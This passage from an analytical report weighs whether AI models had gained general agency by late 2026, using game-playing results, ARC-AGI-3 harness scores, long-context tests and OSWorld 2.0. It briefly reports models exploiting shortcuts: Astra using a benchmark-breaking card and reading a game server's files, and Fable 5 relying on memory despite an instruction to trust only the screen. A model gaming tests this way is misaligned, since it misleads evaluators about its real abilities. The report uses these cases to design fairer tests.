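ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The Standard score is the right one for comparing companies or measuring progress since March. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which mixes the two harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. The Provider Adapter score is better for judging whether an AI system can learn these games at all, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking, and a company using an AI for work would let it do so too.

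Later models show the same gap. Faisal gives both scores for the Gemini and GPT-6.2 models. For Fable 5.2, the higher score comes from ARC Prize's results page, which does not name the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
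| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI claimed at Astra's launch that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, meaning the benchmark has almost no room left to show improvement. This is true of Astra's Provider Adapter scores but not its Standard scores. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and noted that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

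On the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even once models could solve the games. But Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with $13 to $18 per game for a human tester.

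### Does this amount to general agency?

Astra's success meets one of Besiroglu's conditions better than success at most commercial games could, because no walkthrough of the private games is available and the model has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 also measures something that static puzzles do not. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

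But these tiny games are a poor substitute for the long stretch of action in a rich visual world that Besiroglu wanted. A person can see the whole coloured grid at once, undo a mistake and finish a game in about eight minutes.

A more serious doubt is that developers, although they cannot copy the private games, can generate thousands of similar ones and reward a model for solving them. If a model has practised on enough of these, a new game will be unfamiliar only in its details. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, by design or by accident. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved grid puzzles presented only as numbers, it used the ARC puzzles' colour code (3 for green, for example), although nobody had mentioned ARC or the code.

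The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it roughly tied with two models it was expected to beat. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. But his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on, and ARC Prize attributed the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning.

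Astra's results on other interactive work are also less dramatic. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the games, they scored 62.7 and 7.8 percent with the Standard harness. The scales are not comparable, and Sol's low score on the games left more room for improvement. Still, a general advance in agency should have shown up in both. GPT-6.2 Astra is the only model with a perfect score. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in his newsletter, judged in *AI #197* that it had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, though this is one user's impression.

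Specialized systems have scored well in ARC Prize's own competition. In the 2025 preview, the research group Tufa Labs won with 12.58 percent, using a small network that predicted which actions would change the screen. Its leading entry in June 2026, which ARC Prize (2026) describes, was a small open model that played each game by writing and running Python. By December Tufa Labs had won the full contest with 72.56 percent on private games. The runner-up was 1.4 points behind, according to a press release from its backers, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Engineers built these systems for this one kind of game, so a fairly high score does not require broad competence.

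As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a system with general agency would have a 95 percent chance of a near-perfect score. In March, when developers had had little opportunity to practise on this format, a system without general agency might have had a 2 percent chance, so a near-perfect score would have had a likelihood ratio of almost 50. By September the public games had been available for months, so 50 percent may be a fairer guess than 2 percent. That reduces the ratio to 1.9, enough to raise a 10 percent credence in an agency unlock to 17 percent. A forecaster who doubts that OpenAI trained Astra on look-alike games should choose a lower figure. At 20 percent, the ratio is nearly 5 and her credence rises from 10 to about 35 percent.

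## Can AI finish a full-length commercial game it has never seen?

By December 2026, AI systems had finished several full-length commercial games, including *Pokémon Red*, *Portal* and *Minecraft*. People have explained all of these games in detail online. There appears to be no documented case of an AI finishing a commercial game released after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

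Games can be unfamiliar to a model to different degrees. If a game has public walkthroughs, the model may remember the whole route. If the game is obscure, or somebody has altered its map, the model has only a little relevant advice. If the game came out after the training cutoff, the model can use only what carries over from similar games. Besiroglu asked for a game released after the cutoff, but almost all the evidence concerns games with walkthroughs.

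### Pokémon after Mount Moon

The longest record of AI playing one game is *Claude Plays Pokémon*, a live stream of Anthropic's models attempting *Pokémon Red*. David Hershey of Anthropic built it to see how Claude handles very long tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*.

In early 2025, Claude got stuck in Mount Moon despite knowing the way out. This mattered to Erdil because more training text might not have fixed the problem. When he raised the example with Patel, Patel answered that the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

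Claude took another year to finish the game. Bradshaw (2026), in *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, follows the stream through three models and counts their progress in steps, where a step is one round of looking, reasoning and pressing buttons. Claude Opus 4.5 got through Mount Moon in about 1,000 steps. It then spent about 50,000 in an office tower, because it treated items on the floor as worthless and the key card it needed was one of them. A mansion full of switches and barriers took another 112,000. Opus 4.6 reached the last dungeon, Victory Road, after only 30,000 steps but was stuck there for months because it couldn't work out where to push the boulders. Opus 4.7 solved those puzzles and finished the game in May 2026.

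Bradshaw's post describes this as an accumulation of small improvements rather than a leap. Hershey had also changed the harness, adding tools for enlarging parts of the screen and storing screenshots, and letting the model queue more button presses in one step. The new harness lacked some earlier help, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's decisions. Nobody has run the older models on the newer harness, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Opus 4.7 was also lucky that none of its Pokémon had learned Dig, a move that previous Claude models had used to escape from caves when they got stuck, which reset the puzzles inside.

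The result should not have surprised forecasters much by then. A reader who followed the question on Metaculus commented that in 2025 its users had expected Claude to finish much sooner than it did, but that from February 2026 they mostly expected it to finish in May or June.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* a year before Claude finished the near-identical *Red*, but it had far more help. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* describes a harness that gave it game data, a text map and two specialised copies of Gemini, one for planning routes and one for boulder puzzles. The developer, who did not work for Google, also stepped in at times. Later runs removed much of this help. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished the game with help comparable to Claude's, although it could write its own route-finding programs. OpenAI's GPT-5 also finished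 a Pokémon game in 2025, in 6,470 steps, but a step can contain one button press or many, so this figure does not show that it played more efficiently than Claude.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported a much cleaner result, in which Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or other information from the game.

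| Model and game | Result | Time or actions | What the harness supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Pokémon Blue* | Finished, May 2025 | Several hundred hours | Screenshots with a grid, position, team, text map, regular summaries, helpers for routes and boulders |
| Claude Opus 4.5, *Pokémon Red* | Stuck in the last dungeon, early 2026 | About 200,000 steps | Screenshots, labels for items and characters, notes |
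| Claude Opus 4.7, *Pokémon Red* | Finished, May 2026 | Steps not comparable with earlier runs | Screenshots with walkable squares highlighted, zoom, stored images, notes |
| Claude Fable 5, *Pokémon FireRed* | Finished, June 2026 | Not published | Screenshots only |
| GPT-6 Astra, *Portal* | Finished, September 2026 | 3,336 tool calls, about 24 hours | Screenshots, player's position, pauses for thinking |
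| Four Gemini 4 Argon agents, *Minecraft* | Finished, October 2026 | 2,783 programs, 27 hours | Text reports on the game, a library of controls, shared notes |

*Portal* is a puzzle game played in three-dimensional rooms, so it tests spatial reasoning that Pokémon's flat maps do not. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run cost $571. The recording lasts about two hours without the pauses, so Astra spent most of the 24 hours thinking. CozyBlaze, the hobbyist who ran the experiment, warned against treating it as a benchmark. tbreak's *GPT-6 Astra completes Portal* adds that players have thoroughly documented the game's rooms and solutions.

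*Minecraft* generates a new world for each game, so the agents could not have memorised a route, but its rules and the steps to killing the final dragon are widely known. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that nobody assigned the agents roles or a strategy. They divided the work among themselves, died 605 times and used $810 of computation at Gemini's list price. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) adds that they played on the easy setting and never saw the screen. Each agent wrote short programs to move, dig or fight, then read a report of the result.

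The fight with the dragon took almost 14 hours because ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing it. Around hour 21, one agent finally found that it could stack blocks of earth beside a pillar, climb up and break the crystal by hitting it. The team then destroyed all ten and killed the dragon within about five and a half hours. The agents did change a failing plan. But *Minecraft* guides explain how to break the crystals, so the agents may also have taken hours to use something the model already knew, as Claude had in Mount Moon.

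### Playing from memory

Anthropic did not publish its *FireRed* harness or say how many actions or attempts the run took. In July 2026, the blogger qingze tried to reproduce the run and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. On each turn, qingze's harness gave Fable 5 a screenshot and the model's own notes, and the model could control the game only by pressing buttons. It won the first of eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. From this, qingze estimates that the whole game, which takes a person about 25 hours, would take the model tens of thousands of turns and cost low thousands of dollars.

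The logs showed that Fable 5 relied heavily on its memory of the game, although the blogger had told it to trust only the screen and its notes. Just after choosing its first Pokémon, it wrote down a plan to collect an item called Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city, 141 turns before the game mentioned the parcel. Its notes were also full of the English names of places and characters, even though the game was in Chinese.

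Fable 5 could therefore act on what it knew about the game. That answers Erdil's complaint about Mount Moon, but as models get better at using remembered walkthroughs, finishing a well-known game becomes weaker evidence of how they would cope without them.

With the same harness, Fable 5 did much worse at *Pokémon Crystal*, also in Chinese. It failed to get past the first road in 763 turns, despite several restarts. qingze thinks the model had a vaguer memory of that game. This is plausible, but there was only one session of each game, and the road's ledges may just have been hard to navigate. The blogger proposed a better experiment, using a version of Pokémon with a rearranged map, where remembering the original would be a disadvantage.

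### An obscure board game

The best evidence about a little-known game comes from *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because models are unlikely to have memorised it and it requires very little spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* describes learning a game as a reasonable stand-in for learning a new job, since both involve working something out from scratch.

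A model plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times and can take notes between attempts. It has the full rulebook but has to discover which 21 objectives earn points. Its score is the better of its last two attempts. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out, and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours of play under similar conditions. One player found all 21 objectives.

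When EBR-bench launched in July 2026, models hardly improved with practice. Epoch AI offered its human players a bonus for reaching ten objectives, a level it labelled "better than AI". By September, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-6 Astra's average was above the median human's, and leading models occasionally matched the best human. Astra had learned to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty, as had the best human player. Epoch AI then banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from a run without it. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 found five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, so it was evidently learning from experience.

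This is a substantial result for general agency because the task is long and unfamiliar, and weak visual perception cannot explain a failure. One attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours. But the full campaign lasts 20 to 25 days, and the models play only the first five. No AI seems to have played an obscure or altered commercial game from start to finish.

### Games released after the training cutoff

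*Slay the Spire 2* came out in March 2026. The player builds a deck of cards, fights a series of battles and starts again after dying. That month, ndwang spent $100 testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the game, using a program that turned everything a human player would see into text (*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, 2026). The models could keep notes from one game to the next.

The two models played four games as a new character, the Necrobinder, and never beat the boss at the end of the first act. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion that absorbs damage, and one attack gets stronger as the companion's health rises. The game's text included this information every turn, but neither model built a strategy around it. Opus did much better with a character from the original game, whose tactics people have discussed online for years, and reached the boss of the second act. This boss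 starts a countdown and gives the player cards that delay it. Opus wrote that it did not know what would happen when the countdown reached zero, decided to wait and find out, and died.

ndwang noticed that both models filled their notes with summaries but never with questions to investigate. They also reopened rewards they had just declined, dozens of times, and were surprised each time to find the same cards. This was a clear failure on a new game, though one person's experiment with models that better ones soon replaced. Fable 5 went on to reach the last act of the original *Slay the Spire* three times as often as Opus 4.8 did, according to Anthropic, but the original is a well-known game.

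In *10k challenge*, the programmer vjeux offers $10,000 to anyone whose AI finishes *Gambonanza*, a turn-based game on Steam inspired by chess. He won the game in about two hours on his first attempt. The AI has to play from the screen with a mouse, without human help or any instructions written for that game. The challenge page listed no winner on 23 August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Nobody seems to have published a serious attempt, so the lack of a winner is not evidence that current models would fail.

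The record on new games therefore consists of one documented failure by older models and no published attempts by the strongest ones. The failure is evidence against an agency unlock in early 2026. The lack of published attempts is very weak evidence against one in late 2026. It counts slightly because companies and hobbyists like to publicise such successes and would probably have done so if success were easy.

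### Could the problem be eyesight?

VideoGameBench, an academic test, demands good vision and quick reactions because the model plays from raw screenshots while the game keeps running. The best models completed 0.48 percent of it, according to qingze, and no more than 0.9 percent of *Pokémon Crystal*. Those results predate Fable 5. A low score could come from misreading the screen, reacting too late or planning badly, so someone who thinks models already have general agency could blame the first two.

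Victory Road shows how hard it can be to tell vision failures from reasoning failures. Bradshaw wrote that Opus 4.6 got stuck because it could not see the floor switches, and that Opus 4.7 could. But a viewer replied that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd-looking tile and even suggested it might be a switch, then dismissed it as decoration and went back to pushing boulders at random. If so, the main problem was reasoning. Bradshaw's explanation fits Opus 4.7's success, but the viewer's observations are more detailed, and both problems probably played a part.

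Text games remove vision and speed from the comparison. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* tests models on classic text adventures, where a model's history of play can exceed 100,000 tokens. Models often acted as if they had picked up items they had not, or walked in circles. As the history grew, they became more likely to repeat old actions than to form new plans. In one game, most of them struggled to get back down a cliff. Poor vision can't explain these failures or the ones in *Slay the Spire 2*.

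Slow reactions are easy to handle by pausing the game, as CozyBlaze did for *Portal*. Removing vision is more of a compromise, because Besiroglu wanted a model to combine images with long-term action. A model that wins only when it receives the game as text has shown that it can plan, but not that it could do most remote work.

### Agents trained on many games

Google DeepMind built SIMA, released in 2024, to play many different games using only the screen and a written instruction. The researchers tested it on 600 basic skills, each lasting up to ten seconds. After training on several games, it did almost as well in a new one as an agent trained on that game. This shows that simple skills carry over, but ten seconds is too short to test planning. In his 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Erdil had set a higher standard. He said he would probably change his mind substantially if an AI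 became decent at an unfamiliar shooting game after about an hour of play.

Lumine 2 is much closer to a human player. A team led by Weihao Tan at Nanyang Technological University announced it in December 2026. AUTOMATON's *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる* reports that Lumine 2 finished *Cyberpunk 2077*, a large role-playing game from 2020, within 24 hours. It watches the game in real time, remembers the last 24 seconds of video and up to 15 notes, and controls the keyboard and mouse. The researchers measured its close combat, shooting, menu use, navigation and driving in games such as *The Witcher 3* and *Forza Horizon 5*. A first stage of extra training improved all five skills, but a later stage made its shooting worse. Its ability varied greatly from game to game.

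Lumine 2 is the best evidence that slow reactions need not stop an AI from finishing a modern game. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games, because *Cyberpunk 2077* has been popular for years and the agent's training was designed for this kind of play. Older game-playing systems often depended on details of their training. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* notes that changing the colours or positions on the screen can make such an agent useless. But *Lmgame Bench* found that training a model on *Sokoban* and *Tetris* improved its performance on various other tasks. Practice on games can evidently produce some general skill, so it makes sense to test agents trained this way on new games rather than disqualify them.

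### A test that would meet Besiroglu's description

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, made a similar proposal after the first Pokémon runs. In his talk *Measuring AGI* (2025), he said that AI had already mastered 50 known games with unlimited training, but nobody had shown an AI beating 100 games that neither it nor its developer had seen. ARC-AGI-3 applied this idea to very small games, and the rules below would apply it to commercial ones. The exact numbers in these rules are a matter of judgement, but the testers should set them before any model plays.

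| Element | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of games | An independent panel draws 20 single-player Steam games at random from several genres, excluding sequels and remakes | Nobody can pick games that suit a model |
| Release date | The game and any demo come out after the developer has finished training the model | The model cannot have read about the game |
| Information | No internet access, and no reading of the game's files or memory | The model has to learn by playing |
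| Harness | Screenshots, keyboard, mouse, notes and general memory features; no maps, route planners, hints or human help | The result reflects the model and not the engineer |
| Speed | The game pauses while the model thinks | Slow reactions do not count as poor planning |
| Human comparison | Ten adults new to the game play without guides, and at least eight must finish it | Most people can do what the test requires |
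| Time limit | Three times the median human playing time, not counting pauses | The model cannot try everything at random |
| Attempts | One per game, with the saving and reloading that the game allows | Nobody can report only the best run |

The ban on reading game files is necessary because models can exploit them effectively. Astra completed every quest in a World of Warcraft starting area in 40 minutes without seeing the game, according to *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* in Tom's Hardware. It looked up the quests in the server's database and planned its routes with the server's navigation files, which takes skill, but not the skill Besiroglu had in mind.

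One game would not be enough, since results can vary widely even between attempts at the same game. On the text adventure *So Far*, scores ranged from 0 to more than 70 percent across runs, according to BetaNews' *Can AI versus text adventures*. A reasonable pass mark for the Steam test would be 10 of the 20 games. If the games were independent, a model with a 10 percent chance of finishing each one would pass less than once in 100,000 tests, while a model with an 80 percent chance would pass 99.9 percent of the time. The weaker model would still have an 88 percent chance of finishing at least one game, so a single success would be weak evidence.

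To measure how much poor vision lowers scores, the testers could rerun the same models on any games that let a program describe the screen in text, and report those scores separately. A model that passed with text but failed with screenshots would be planning well enough to pass but held back by its vision.

Money should not be a serious obstacle. Testing each model on 20 games would cost between about $11,000 and $32,000 at the prices of the *Portal* and *Minecraft* runs. The human players would cost more. At the $30 an hour that Epoch AI paid, 200 playthroughs averaging ten hours would cost $60,000, though the testers could reuse the results for every model that finished training before the games came out.

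## Can models combine long context, images and action in unfamiliar software?

Besiroglu wanted to see models succeed in every kind of software, and most remote jobs involve several programs at once. When Patel suggested that the rest of computer work consists of tasks like booking a flight, Erdil replied that everything people do is also made up of simple movements, and that the hard part is combining them. Developers often test these abilities separately, with one test for how well a model remembers a long text and another for how well it reads a screen.

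A model's context window is the amount of text, images or other input it can take into account at once. Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens of text and images, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article on the model's launch. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. A window of this size can hold all the material for a long job, but the model may still overlook most of it.

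### Finding a fact, combining facts and acting on them

In the easiest test of long context, a model must find one fact hidden in a long text. For example, a million tokens of old novels might contain the sentence "The storeroom code is 4172", and the user asks for the code. The model only has to match the question to one sentence, which an ordinary text search could do.

Combining related facts is harder. Suppose a year of warehouse messages records boxes arriving, leaving and moving between shelves, and the user asks how many are on shelf C now. Forty messages affect the answer, including some that correct earlier ones, and no single message contains it. A model that reads each message correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get the total right only 67 percent of the time.

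A model may need to act on something it saw hours earlier without a question to remind it. Suppose an assistant arranging a conference sees on a floor plan that a room can only be reached by stairs. Four hours later, it reads in an email that a speaker scheduled in that room uses a wheelchair. It should move the talk, although neither the email nor its instructions mention the stairs. This requires it to understand an image, remember a detail that seemed unimportant, recognise why it matters now and change the booking.

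### How scores fall as the input grows

The best models have almost mastered the first kind of task. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, the standard long-context test, as largely saturated for them. OpenAI uses a harder retrieval test called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one.

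Scores fall faster when models must combine information. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about documents. Their scores fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, and fell most on questions that required combining several documents. *AgentLongBench* (2026) requires models to deduce the answer to a puzzle from long records of an agent's earlier actions.

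| Model | Task | Scores by length of input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Retrieval among eight similar items | 100% at 256,000–512,000 tokens; 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retrieval among eight similar items | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000; 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Questions about documents | 93.9% at 32,000; 87.9% at 128,000; 82.7% at 200,000 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | Combining several documents | 93.1% at 32,000; 60.7% at 200,000 |
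| Grok 4.1 | Puzzles from an agent's history | Above 50 up to 2 million |
| GPT-4.1 | Puzzles from an agent's history | Below 30 at 1 million |

*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost about the same number of points each time the input doubled. Beyond that, some models' scores stayed fairly steady while others' fell sharply, so a good score at 128,000 tokens doesn't reliably predict a model's score at a million. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents, most models scored above 70 percent when the description of their surroundings took up 8,000 tokens, but their accuracy dropped quickly as the description grew.

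Length is only part of what makes long-context tasks difficult. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in a group that mostly did well on the easier questions, but every model's performance fell sharply as the difficulty rose.

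Most of these results come from open models or models released early in 2026, so they probably understate what Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do. Scores are rising. On GraphWalks, where a model follows links through a large network described in text, the reference site jc-aiwiki lists 79.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 at a million tokens and 68.1 percent for Opus 4.8. But in all of these tests except *LOCA-bench*, the model only has to answer a question.

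### OSWorld 2.0

Early computer-use agents struggled with very simple pages. In his March 2025 discussion with Erdil, Barnett described OpenAI's Operator looping and failing to work out which button led to the next page. Both thought the model could have explained what to do if asked. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on a corrected version of OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes each.

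XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators then built a much harder version, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agent works from screenshots in real programs, including the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the design program FreeCAD, and on 31 websites that the researchers host. About three-quarters of the tasks involve more than one program or website.

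One task is to submit an expenses claim. The agent reads the company's policy, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, takes the employee's details from an old report, and enters everything into an awkward website. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

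The researchers check the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI explains that full completion means passing every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average fraction passed. On a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that passes 26 earns 96 percent partial credit but no credit for full completion. If an agent passed each checkpoint 95 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would fully complete about a quarter of such tasks.

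In June 2026, Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks, the best result at the time, at a cost of about $72 per task. Its partial score was 54.8 percent. Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

Agents mostly managed the individual clicks and the coding. They failed because they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through a task and submitted work without checking it. In the expenses task, one agent read the account codes and compared the bank charges correctly, then submitted a claim with wrong details and missing documents. In another task, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

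Task length does not explain every failure. Of the tasks that people can finish in under half an hour, only 11 percent were easy for agents. On a booking site with a moving pop-up, an agent could see the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. In a video-editing task, agents worked from still frames and lost the timing of the transitions. Understanding a long video would be harder, because an agent would have to follow movement and connect events hours apart. Even Lumine 2 keeps only the last 24 seconds of video.

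Some agents avoid the screen where they can. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. This can be a sensible way to do a job, but success this way is weaker evidence that the model can combine vision with action. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent command-line tools as well as a mouse and keyboard, so its results on the same tasks are also weaker evidence of that ability.

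### Why 72.6 percent is not comparable with 20.6 percent

Astra's advance on Opus 4.8 is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's figure for Astra is a partial score, and Opus 4.8 already had 54.8 percent on that measure. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection and reported the best result at any reasoning setting. Steel.dev, which tracks scores on the test, says OpenAI used the August release, in which the tasks and grading had changed since June. On the same offline tasks, OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2 percent, 2.4 points behind Astra.

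OpenAI's announcement gives no full-completion score for Astra, but several newer systems have one. The table combines Steel.dev's records with the leaderboard on the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
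| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks, August release |

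Sai and one run of Opus 5 both had partial scores of about 73 percent, but Sai completed only 28 percent of the tasks and the Opus 5 run 33 percent. If Astra converts partial progress into completed tasks at a similar rate, it would complete around 30 percent of them.

The two results for Opus 5 use the same reasoning setting, and Snorkel AI does not explain why they differ. The higher score, 44.33 percent, matches 43 tasks out of 97 but no whole number of tasks out of 108, so that run may have left some tasks out. A cautious reading is that the best full-completion score rose from about 20 percent in June to between 30 and 45 percent by November.

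Faulty grading may also hide some successes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures on five older tests and found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7 percent of cases the grader had rejected a task the agent had done, and in 4.7 percent the task itself was broken. If OSWorld 2.0 wrongly rejected 10.7 percent of its failures, a score of 31 percent should be about 7 points higher. The correction is probably smaller, because the test's designers had people solve each task and checked whether correct work was being rejected. Dong and colleagues did not check recorded successes, some of which may have been wrongly accepted.

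OSWorld 2.0 only partly tests the use of unfamiliar software. LibreOffice and GIMP have been around for decades and have many tutorials. The researchers built the expenses site and several others themselves, so an agent has to work out how to use them, but they resemble widely used sites. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, a month before the benchmark came out, so its training data is unlikely to have included the tasks. But the tasks are now public, and developers could train later models on them or on imitations.

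### Can notes take the place of memory?

A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed once people start using it. When a job no longer fits in the context window, developers rely on substitutes for memory. The model can write notes and reread them. The harness can replace older material with a summary, or store everything and retrieve the passages that seem relevant to the current step.

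These methods can lose important details. Suppose a programming agent tries a repair that fails because two components use different date formats. If the summary records only that the repair failed, the agent may try something similar a few hours later. OpenAI changed its programming agent, Codex, for this reason. Astra can now keep notes that remain available after its context window fills up, and search the earlier material for anything the notes left out.

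The choice of method can greatly affect results, as Astra's two ARC Prize scores showed, but more elaborate memory does not always help. In *AgentLongBench*, models that read the whole history mostly beat those with retrieval or memory systems, because every earlier clue mattered and the systems dropped some. *Trained Agentic Context Management* trained a small model to manage its own context. When asked to find the most common words, the model adopted a shortcut that discarded information and worked less well as documents got longer.

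Forecasters disagree about whether such methods are enough for a job that lasts months. Aschenbrenner thought a very long context might be enough, and Wiblin's account of agents improving without lasting learning supports that view.

Erdil told Patel, however, that many human skills lack very good training data. Workers learn these skills by practising, and it is not obvious that an AI could learn them by reading. Notes give a model more information, but Claude already had the information it needed to leave Mount Moon and still got stuck. Lasting learning would instead change the model's weights as it works, so it would get better at the job without having to look anything up. But new training can damage old abilities, and a company would have to check each altered copy.

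The main question is how much of a job people can put into words. A bookkeeper can write down which code applies to taxi fares, but she may be unable to explain how she spots a suspicious invoice. A model could learn from hundreds of past invoices kept in its context, which weakens the objection, but it would have to learn from them again each time.

Claude Opus 5.5 improved over ten attempts at Epoch AI's board game, which is some evidence that notes can support real learning, but those attempts would take a person a working week at most. Snorkel AI lists a Continual Learning Bench, which measures improvement over a sequence of related tasks, but its leading entries are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both much older than Astra. To settle the dispute, researchers could give an agent and a group of new employees the same unfamiliar software for several months. Notes would not be enough if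 the employees kept improving after the agent had stopped.

### What would count as an unlock?

The evidence would be convincing if a model fully completed at least 80 percent of a set of multi-hour tasks in newly written programs whose conventions no existing software shares. The model would work from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, and some instructions would change partway through. It should succeed about as often on the longest tasks as on the shortest. The testers should first confirm that most people new to the programs can do the tasks, and keep the programs private so that developers cannot practise on them.

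Separate gains in vision, memory and control would be much weaker evidence than gains on tasks that need all three, as OpenAI's own results illustrate. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find an item on the screen of a professional program, Astra scored 92.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9. On MRCR, which tests recall from long inputs, Astra led by more than 22 points at the longest lengths. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, where a model needs vision, memory and control together, it led by only 7 points. The scales differ, so the comparison is inexact, but big improvements in vision and memory evidently did not produce an equally big improvement on tasks that combine them with control.

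An example with invented probabilities shows how much this matters to a forecaster. Suppose a large gain on any one of the three abilities is 90 percent likely if an agency unlock has occurred and 70 percent likely if it has not, since developers can train for each ability directly. Gains on all three would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, even if they were independent, and would raise a 10 percent credence in an unlock to 19 percent. If success on the joint test were 70 percent likely with an unlock and 5 percent likely without one, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 14 and raise the same credence to 61 percent.

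No published result comes close to passing such a test. Models fully complete 30 to 45 percent of tasks in mostly familiar software, which is evidence against an unlock by November 2026. That evidence was stronger in June, when the figure was 20.6 percent. If scores keep improving at that rate, forecasters should expect to revise their estimates often.

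## How long a task can AI complete on its own?

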